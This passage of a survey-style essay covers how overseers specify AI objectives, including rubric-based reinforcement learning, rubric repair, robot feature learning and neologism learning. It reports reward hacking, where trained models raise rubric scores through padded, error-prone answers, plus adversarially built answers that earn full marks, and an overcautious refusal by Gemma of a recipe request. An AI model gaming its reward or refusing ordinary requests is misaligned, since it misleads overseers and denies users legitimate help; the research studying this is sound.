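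A model that shares a word with people may also not think of it unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list the properties that came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, using the instructions from an earlier study of people. They sorted the answers into four categories, such as word associations or emotions and internal states, and compared how often each category came up for each noun. No model's correlation with the human answers exceeded 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer properties related to feelings than people did, and larger models did no better.

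The result changed when the researchers named the dimensions. When asked to rate how strongly 751 nouns related to emotion, morality and 12 other dimensions, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models came closer to that ceiling. The gap in the first task may look wider than it is, because the ceiling comes from comparing group averages, and one person's four answers would presumably match the average less well.

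In a study by Bond and colleagues, business students likewise recognized more objectives than they could list unaided. An overseer can expect a language model to apply the word "well-being" fairly well when given it, but has less reason to expect the model to suggest an attribute the overseer has not named, particularly one that concerns how people feel.

Models can also rely too much on the word. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) tested six models on requests that raise child-safety concerns, some with recognizable cues of harm and some without. Without the cues, the failure rate was 80 percentage points higher for Qwen3.5-27B, 54 for GPT-5.4-mini and 48 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Adding a single word associated with harm reduced failures in most of the models. These three are among their makers' smaller models, and larger ones may do better. But the pattern is what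 one would expect if the models applied "child safety" mainly to requests that sound dangerous.

People and models also draw the boundaries of moral words differently. People see a severe injury as a more typical harm than a slap. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports that how close an action lies to the centre of its moral category inside a model never correlated above 0.55 with human judgements of typicality. Training the models to match those judgements made them more robustly safe, so people can narrow this kind of gap when they have judgements to supply. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compares communities of AI agents on the social network Moltbook with human communities on the same topics. The agents and humans used the same terms in different contexts, especially where discussion draws on personal experience and emotion.

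Knowing existing words helps a system least with an attribute that nobody has put into words. A language model trained on text from before women met to discuss Carmita Wood's case could not have learned the phrase "sexual harassment". It might still have grouped scattered accounts of the same treatment, since a model can represent a pattern that has no name. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for such machine concepts. But the model would have needed those accounts, and Wood's own application gave only "personal reasons". People would have written even less about an attribute that had always been secure.

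## What happens when missing criteria are added to a training rubric

Language models apply ordinary words fairly well once someone supplies them, so an overseer can now write much of an objective in plain English. Developers do this with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria. A second language model, the judge, scores each output against the rubric. Developers use rubrics mainly where no program can check the answer, as with medical advice. A rubric is a proxy objective built from listed terms, so rubric training is a practical test of what happens when someone adds missing terms.

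### How a rubric becomes a reward

For each criterion, the judge returns a mark g, which is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Desirable properties have positive weights w and undesirable ones have negative weights. In the version used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is

R = (sum of w × g over desirable criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over undesirable ones) ÷ (sum of |w| over all criteria).

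Suppose the rubric for a question about a sore throat has three criteria: "advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts" (weight 5), "names three possible causes" (3) and "recommends leftover antibiotics" (−2). An answer that gives the advice, names one cause and doesn't mention antibiotics earns (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. If the same answer gets a painkiller dose wrong, it still earns 0.7, because no criterion covers doses.

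During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes an answer more likely if it beats the group's average and less likely if it falls short. The strength of the push is the answer's *advantage*:

A = (R − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

### Separating judge error from missing criteria

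In *reward hacking*, the optimized score rises while the model's output moves away from what the score was meant to measure. This can happen because the judge credits an answer for things it doesn't contain or because the rubric leaves something out.

To tell them apart, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One judge supplied the rewards during training. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which was not used in training, evaluated the results.

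The paper measured judge error by keeping the answers and rubrics fixed and replacing the training judge with the panel. At each checkpoint, it calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to pass were rejected by all three panel members. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent over the medical run. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common mistake was to pass an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement.

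To find gaps in the rubric, the panel compared answers to 500 medical prompts both with and without it. The answers came from the base model, meaning the model before this training, and from the model trained in the run with the stronger training judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

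The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Base model | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by about 1.1 points, but every other score fell: conciseness by 2.9 points, relevance by 1.1, factual correctness by 0.85 and safety by 0.15. Answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more false claims. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the content criteria tended to make more claims and more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The model seems to have made more errors mostly because it said more.

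### Why the list of things to avoid stays short

Mahmoud and colleagues then had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for those 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to avoid something, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6 percent. The remaining 1.1 percent fitted neither group. Over training, the share of criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent in the first group and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent in the second.

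They explain the imbalance by how hard each list is to write. Someone who knows medicine can write down most of what a good answer about sore throats should mention, but no one can list all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated, off topic, overconfident or subtly false. A good example answer also helps only with the list of things to mention, because it doesn't contain the mistakes that the other list should forbid.

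A rubric writer can cover a class of failures with one general criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements". That shortens the list, but the judge then has to check every claim in the answer, including claims the writer never imagined. Criteria of this kind carried 3.6 percent of the weight in the medical rubrics. The share of them that answers satisfied rose slightly, from 36.2 to 39.1 percent, while the panel's separate rating of factual correctness fell. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because not every rubric had such a criterion, but they give little reason to think a general criterion is enough.

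The usual advice on writing criteria makes this harder. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) have a language model write some of their rubrics and tell it to make each criterion a yes-or-no question that is as objective as possible. They give "Response is too verbose" as a bad criterion and "Response is less than 500 words long" as the corrected version. A judge can easily check the corrected version, but a padded 490-word answer would pass.

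Conciseness and relevance also resemble the secure values that people leave unnamed until they start to lose them. The base model already scored well on both, so whoever wrote the rubrics had little reason to mention them. Safety started just as high and barely fell, and the rubrics gave 8.4 percent of their weight to safety disclaimers. This is the expected result if listing a quality protects it, but one training run is weak evidence.

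However, these qualities all had names. The "rubric-free" judges received a list of five and instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. The reversal shows the harm from omitting or underweighting qualities that the researchers could easily name, but it can't show how much a training run loses on qualities that nobody thought to ask the judges about.

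The evidence has other limits. Human experts agreed reasonably well with the panel on individual criteria, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't check the panel's overall preferences in the same way. They also didn't retrain the model with more criteria about what to avoid, so the link between the weighting and the decline is a correlation. They ran each configuration with only one random seed, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. They found a milder form of the same pattern on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with more balanced rubrics.

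### The list or the sum

A later paper, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), reproduces the reversal and offers a different explanation. It argues that the problem comes largely from adding up the scores, because a model that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with unrequested advice. In one example, a trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

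The experiments used Qwen3-4B and two scores. *Coverage* is the score on the kind of detailed criteria that training rewards, and *appropriateness* is the score on physicians' criteria that training never used.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited in length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
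| Same criteria in groups, credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

The last row also adds terms. Each group gets a *failure clause*, a sentence naming something that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. Before training, inserting a needless high-risk test into an answer barely changed the ordinary reward (+0.3 points) but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8 points. However, removing the clauses lowered appropriateness after training only from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

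The two explanations are compatible. Summing lets a response make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones, and omitting criteria leaves some failures unpenalized. Changing how the criteria are summed isn't a complete fix, since the best variant still ends 17 points below the base model. Grouping the original criteria also helped much less in science than in medicine.

Developers can also reduce the problem without adding criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics. The training judge's score rose to 72 percent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent and then fell. Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. Over the later part of a science run, dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger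 judge's average score from 50.4 to 57.4 percent. Dropout makes each criterion harder to exploit, but it can't reward a quality that the rubric leaves out.

### Adding criteria by comparing answers

If nobody can list every failure beforehand, a developer can try to add criteria as failures appear. Rezaei and colleagues automate this during training. Suppose someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention it and earn full marks. One also says that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful, while the other includes a remark about solubility in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Anyone who compares the two answers can see what the rubric is missing.

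Before each update, the method goes through these steps for every prompt:

1. The current model and a *control* model each write eight answers. The control is either the model as it was before training or the model from the previous step.
2. Another language model, the extractor, compares the answers in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
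3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the answers on the old and new criteria together.

Rezaei and colleagues support this with a bound. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some listed and some not, and compare the training step the model takes with the step it would take if the rubric were complete. They prove that

size of the error ≤ G × (sum of the absolute weights of the unlisted criteria),

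where G measures how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in its parameters. If the rubric lacks two criteria with weights 3 and 5, the error is at most 8G, and adding the second brings the limit down to 3G.

The bound makes the case for adding terms precise, but nobody can calculate it because it depends on the weights of unlisted criteria. It also assumes that every listed criterion is part of what the overseer wants, so the proof doesn't cover the harm from adding one that isn't. An extractor could add such a criterion by copying an accidental feature of an answer into the rubric, as people did in Szymanski and colleagues' study.

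The new criteria helped in the experiments. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, training on human-written rubrics raised the win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 30.0 to 46.4 percent. Online elicitation raised it to 54.0 percent with the original model as the control and to 55.0 percent with the previous step's model. Training on a fixed set of general requirements gave 44.4 percent, and training on criteria drawn from single answers gave 48.1 percent, so comparing answers to find criteria seems to matter.

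Much of this gain came with longer answers. On AlpacaEval's second win rate, which corrects for length, training with human-written rubrics brought no improvement (28.0 percent, against 28.2 before training), while online elicitation reached 31.5 and 30.4 percent. So the elicited criteria brought a small improvement that length doesn't explain. Some of these criteria describe what to avoid, such as that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

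Mahmoud and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, list online updating among the natural next steps for their problem. The benchmark gains don't show whether it would have prevented the reversal. The new criteria also aren't approved by a person. The extractor determines which differences matter and how much, so the overseer would have to trust those choices or read thousands of criteria, each written for one prompt.

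### Repairing a rubric for spreadsheets

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, apply the same idea to rubrics for evaluating AI agents. They present it as an automated form of the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed in people, with differences between attempts in place of a person's grades. They illustrate it with an invented request to add a Total column to the Q3 sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric has three criteria, which look sufficient until one applies them to three attempts:

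| Attempt | New column labelled Total | Each total is correct | No other sheet modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live formulas | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same numbers pasted as constants | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Live formulas, and a restyled header on another sheet | Pass | Pass | Depends on the judge |

The first two attempts get the same score, although only the first will update its totals when someone edits the sales figures. The third attempt shows that "modified" is too vague. RubricCraft has one language model grade each attempt on every criterion and cite its evidence. A second model checks for four defects: criteria that are unfair, missing, impossible to check, or that don't distinguish between any attempts. A third model then repairs the rubric.

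Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, which supplies a reference workbook for each task. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80 percent of the target cells matched the reference. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5 percent of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6 percent for rubrics that the same model wrote from only the task and the source workbook. Of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepts, RubricCraft's rubrics rejected none and the other rubrics rejected 2.6 percent.

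Repairing the rubrics contributed little to this improvement. The main version compared its rubrics with only one attempt per task, and its first drafts graded about as well as the repaired versions. In repeated gradings of one model's outputs, 32.7 percent of the wrong outputs passed under the first drafts and 32.1 percent under the repaired rubrics. The advantage came from better instructions for writing the rubric and from access to the reference solution, which an overseer wouldn't have for a new problem.

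Attempts by three different models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5) led to repairs on 20 tasks where the single attempt had prompted no objection. Where these more varied attempts led to repairs, the rubrics' coverage of the required fixes rose from 38.5 to 48.6 percent. Reviewing agents audited 19 of the 20 new repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 regressions and 4 neutral. They also found that the benchmark's reference was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

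But the rubrics repaired this way passed 40.6 percent of the wrong outputs, more than the unrepaired drafts did. Some of the increase is harmless, because the reference was mistaken and some outputs marked wrong were right, but some comes from repairs that made the rubrics worse. One such repair made the rubric accept a mistake all three models had made.

### When every output agrees

That regression follows from the method. If three capable models all fail a criterion, the criterion may be unfair or all three may be wrong, and the marks are the same either way. RubricCraft has a model re-examine the evidence before changing anything, but a model that shares the mistake may well agree with the other three. The repair can then remove the one criterion that would have caught the error.

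A criterion that every attempt passes is also ambiguous. It may be useless, or it may protect something that no attempt has yet damaged. Hasanbeig and colleagues warn against deleting such criteria automatically, because every attempt can also pass a required safety constraint.

A new criterion also has no effect on GRPO training until the answers in a group differ on it, because the training signal depends only on how rewards compare within the group. Suppose four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a rubric with a total weight of 10, and the overseer adds a criterion with a weight of 10. If every answer meets it, the rewards become 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If every answer fails it, they become 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In both cases, the advantages are still −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

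A step in Rezaei and colleagues' proof shows that the training error depends on how much the unlisted part of quality varies between answers. This is fairly reassuring for an attribute that all the answers have, because leaving it out does no harm at that step if it doesn't vary. Once some answers begin to lose the attribute, comparing answers can reveal the loss while it is still small.

A control from the previous step can hide a slow decline, as shifting baselines did in the fisheries Pauly described. If the control is the original model, a single comparison shows the whole change, even after a thousand small steps. The two controls did about equally well on the benchmarks, but those tests weren't designed to detect gradual losses.

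Comparing answers doesn't reveal a quality that all of them lack. If every answer to a question about a drug omits the same dangerous interaction, no pair differs on it, so the extractor has nothing to report. The extractor also isn't allowed to add the interaction from its own knowledge, because its instructions require every criterion to be based on one of the responses. This rule probably keeps out many irrelevant criteria, but it also limits the rubric to what the models already do.

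*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) handles this risk differently. It lets the model's answers change the wording and weights of a rubric but not its original requirements, because Fan and Yoon worry that revisions would otherwise drift towards whatever the model already does. The method focuses on loose wording, which lets a judge credit content that isn't there. When Fan and Yoon deleted the content a criterion required, GPT-4o-mini still passed the criterion 82 percent of the time. Their method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with a fixed judge. Keeping the original requirements guards against the kind of regression RubricCraft suffered, but the method doesn't add requirements that were missing at the start.

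*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for missing criteria instead of waiting for outputs to disagree. One model deliberately writes a bad answer that earns full marks, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third repairs the rubric. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time across nine test sets, 3.12 points more than the best competing method. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did better in 13 of 15 comparisons.

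The attacks worked best when the attacker wrote out a complete bad answer. When it only described possible defects, accuracy fell to 71.7 percent, barely above the 70.1 percent for unrepaired rubrics. Models, like people, seem to find missing criteria more easily when they have an example. The attacks can expose a failing that no ordinary output has shown, if the attacker can come up with it and the confirming model recognizes it. Any mistake by the confirming model can end up in the rubric.

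All of these methods also use only the output. Someone comparing two news feed rankings can see that one contains more insults, but neither ranking shows how its readers will feel after six months. If flattering answers make users less willing to repair a relationship, as Cheng and colleagues found, the harm happens after the conversation ends. A model that compares a flattering answer with a blunt one might even propose warmth as the missing criterion and give it a positive weight.

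## Teaching or discovering an attribute that has no name

All the rubric methods require a person or a model to write a sentence describing the attribute. An overseer who can't write that sentence may still be able to push a robot's arm to where it should be, pick the better of two answers, or collect examples that have the attribute. Researchers have built methods that turn each of these kinds of input into a new term for the objective. These methods all require that the attribute show up in the data the system receives, that examples with more and less of it exist, and that a person eventually recognize it.

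### Detecting that a feature is missing

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop until its owner pushes the arm aside. The robot scores each path by a weighted sum of *features*, quantities it computes from the state, such as how upright the cup is and the hand's height above the table. It normally treats a push as evidence about the weights. If distance from the laptop isn't among the features, no weights will explain the push, and the robot may wrongly conclude that its owner cares less about the cup or the table.

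To detect such cases, Bobu and colleagues use a standard model of human choice, in which the probability of a path is proportional to

e<sup>β × reward</sup>.

Here β measures how closely people's behaviour follows the reward. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it from the push. Suppose there are only two paths, the planned one and the one the push produces, and the second scores 1 point lower on the known features. If β is 3, the probability that a person would choose the second path is about 0.05. If β is 0, the probability is 0.5, because the known features then don't affect the choice. The robot therefore estimates a β near 0, unless other weights on the same features would make the second path score better. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting weights and asks its owner to teach it a feature.

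So the robot can detect that something is missing without being told what it is. But a clumsy push would also lower the estimate, and an owner who hasn't noticed anything wrong won't push.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

The robot asks for *feature traces*. The owner places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, right above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They do this several times in different directions and from different heights.

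A small neural network φ then learns to give every state a value between 0 and 1. It is trained on pairs of states, with the probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′ set to

e<sup>φ(s)</sup> ÷ (e<sup>φ(s)</sup> + e<sup>φ(s′)</sup>).

Each state in a trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. The starting points of all traces should also score alike, and so should the end points. Ten traces of this length give 7,500 comparisons, so a few movements can provide enough data to train a network.

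The robot adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero and goes back to the original push. The new feature can explain that push, so the robot adjusts the weight and plans a new path, without anyone ever having said "distance from the laptop".

Bobu and colleagues taught a real robot arm six features this way, including the height above the table, the angle of the cup, and a rule for keeping away from a person that was stricter in front of them than at their side. On 10,000 test states, many of them far from any trace, most of the learned features closely matched the intended ones. The hardest feature, which penalized hitting two objects and, less severely, passing between them, matched only roughly.

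They also compared traces with the usual alternative, in which a person demonstrates the whole task and a network learns the reward. In each of three tasks, one feature was missing. Traces gave a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more states. A demonstration mixes information about which features matter with information about how much they matter, whereas a trace isolates one feature.

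In a user study, 12 people used a cursor to drag a simulated robot arm because the pandemic prevented them from using the real one. The features they taught were much closer to the experts' features than to random ones. Rewards built on the users' features also beat rewards learned from expert demonstrations given on the physical robot, though an expert supplied the corrections used to set the weights.

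These users had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly. They assume that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what they were correcting, which is reasonable when the correction is about the robot's hand being above a laptop. But they concede that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

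A tester who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off could perhaps have made a trace by rewriting an answer step by step until the feeling went away. Making a trace for well-being would be much harder, because an overseer can't change a user's life step by step from good to bad.

Even in the laboratory, the network picked up accidental correlations when it received the robot's full state, which consisted of 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and nearby objects, plus the rotation of its hand. Bobu and colleagues therefore gave the network either positions or rotations, and they could choose because they knew which feature they were teaching. An engineer who doesn't know what is missing can't tell which data to leave out, and if the data contain nothing related to the attribute, no number of traces will help.

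### Asking about features already on a list

Bobu's more recent work addresses features that the robot can already compute but that people have taught badly. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may carry it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from these demonstrations whether the person didn't care about the laptop or had no attention to spare for it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses variation to find such features. A feature that people attend to stays fairly constant across their demonstrations, while a neglected one varies widely. The robot compares a feature's variance in the demonstrations with its variance in simulated paths that do or don't optimize it. It then tells the user which features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations.

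In a study with a real robot arm and 12 participants, naming the neglected feature raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards across the test paths. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and first showing participants what the robot would do lowered it by 0.016. These differences are small. The researchers had also told participants all four goals of the task beforehand, so naming the feature directed their attention to a goal they already knew about.

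Using variance this way causes a problem for secure values. If the laptop happened to be equally far away in every demonstration, the low variance would presumably make its distance look well taught, even though nobody had taught anything about it.

In October 2026, the same researchers replaced the new demonstrations with easier questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot show two paths and ask which one the person prefers. Before asking, it sorts its features into three groups and sets its beliefs about their weights accordingly:

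- For well-taught features, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally likely.
- For features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task, it assumes weights near zero.

The robot then picks the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Most of that uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the two paths tend to differ on them. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

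In simulation, this beat standard preference learning by 13.0 percent after five questions and by 11.3 percent after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and features neglected in the demonstrations. The largest gain, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a utensil past a stove and a person, and the neglected features were the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed.

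A study with 12 people found that the adjusted beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and that using both improved it more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But participants didn't reliably feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and some disliked being steered towards one feature. One wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" it over the others. The simulations support this complaint. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, questions with explanations helped at first and then made the reward worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest.

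Merker and colleagues state that they assume a set of candidate features. The robot can find neglected features in that set, but it can't detect that the set is missing one. A feature learned from traces could be added, but the robot would need a word for it before it could tell anyone to focus on it.

In the May version, the filter for irrelevant features relied on the language model to identify what a typical person would consider necessary for the task. That works well for ignoring a nearby apple, but the robot may also ignore something the overseer values if that value is unusual or people rarely write about it.

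### Finding features in people's choices

Companies that train language models already have large collections of people's choices between two answers. An attribute can influence these choices even if nobody mentions it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract such attributes without deciding in advance what to look for.

1. They convert both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and subtract one from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, of which about four are active in any pair.
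2. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another model applies this description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the second model's labels correlate significantly with it.
3. They estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

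The first two steps find the ways in which the paired answers differ, which Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*, without using people's choices between them. The last step finds *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict which answer people pick. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, a developer can't tell from the data whether anyone prefers secular values to traditional ones. The safe drinking water example had the same problem, but with this method a developer can discover the gap before paying anyone to choose.

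Two of the seven datasets show how much this depends on where the answers come from. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, people were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they bring up social justice. A dataset like PRISM could fail to measure a preference about content, however many people took part.

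The expressed preferences include some that a developer would want to know about:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 | 15% |
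| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Averaged across the datasets, these few features improve on guessing by 67 percent as much as a trained reward model does, and by 84 percent as much as the full embeddings do. More of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the embeddings than from the reduction to a few features. An attribute that the embeddings don't capture can't become a feature. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right.

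They also checked the features against reasons annotators had written. In 60.4 percent of 5,000 cases, a language model judged that at least one active feature matched the annotator's reason, compared with 33.3 percent for randomly chosen inactive features. This supports the method, but only for attributes people could already put into words. The cases without a match may include preferences annotators couldn't explain, along with a lot of noise.

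The second step drops any feature that the language model can't adequately describe, which works against finding an unnamed attribute. This makes sense for an analyst who wants readable results, but an overseer with a vague unease is looking for just the kind of consistent difference that is hard to describe. That overseer would do better to keep the rejected features and read the pairs.

Even a clear description can mislead. When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question, and annotators were rejecting irrelevant content. The result could be mistaken for hostility to environmental concerns, though three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. An overseer who added "avoids sustainability" to an objective would have named the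 wrong attribute.

Someone also has to decide whether a preference belongs in the objective. Movva and colleagues' method found a preference against refusals on LMArena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, but the researchers themselves had to judge that this preference was bad. Many of the refusals that lost were correct refusals of toxic requests. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent), and its other scores barely changed.

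### Coining a word from examples

People can also teach a language model a new word by example, as Hewitt and colleagues propose in their paper on the limits of human vocabulary. They add an invented word to the model's vocabulary, place it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer", and adjust its embedding (the model's numerical representation of the word) until the model is more likely to give answers like a set of chosen examples than like a set of rejected ones. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves as before when the word is not used.

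One of their words stands for variety and was trained on sets of deliberately different answers. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's model Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, and even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 percent chance of finding the right number. Random guessing has a 69 percent chance after ten guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

A new word can also teach people about a concept the model already has. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not" this word, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers, so the word revealed something about what Gemma rated as bad.

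A larger test followed in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, where Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each word closed:

(score with the word − normal score) ÷ (score of the examples − normal score).

They then asked Gemma what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's explanation. If the explanation produces the same behaviour, it captures at least part of what the word does to the model.

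| Concept | Gap closed by the new word | By a full description | By the best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

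This evidence suggests that an overseer with a vague unease could collect answers that feel right and answers that feel wrong, train a word on the difference, ask the model to explain the word, and test the explanation. This would turn the feeling into a term that other people can read and discuss.

But all seven concepts already had names, because the researchers produced the examples by giving another model instructions in English. In the case closest to a nameless quality, the new word stood for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigned a higher probability. Using the word produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for showing the model a few examples in the prompt. A program could still score this quality, so nobody had to recognize it by feel.

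A new word may add little where a plain one exists. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, used a different model, Mistral 7B, and trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The word for short answers closed 95.5 percent of the gap, compared with 94.8 percent for the English instruction that had produced the examples. The word for children's answers closed 69.2 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for its instruction, and dropped to 23.4 percent when a prompt used both words. That is discouraging for an overseer who wants to add several new terms to one objective, although the words in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments combined better when the researchers trained them together.

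### When the model can't explain the word

Some of Gemma's explanations worked without making sense to people. It gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65 percent of the gap in length between its usual answers and the examples. The same request also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms *machine-only synonyms*. An overseer could use "lack" to control the model but would learn little from it about what they wanted. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral about their word for children's answers, it sometimes replied with made-up words, such as "Poornessily".

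Newer and larger models don't reliably do better. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained words for unwanted behaviours on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to judge whether a text showed a behaviour, or which of two texts showed more of it, they were 93 to 100 percent accurate for all the words except those for harassment. Producing the right word for a text was harder, with accuracy ranging from about 40 to 100 percent.

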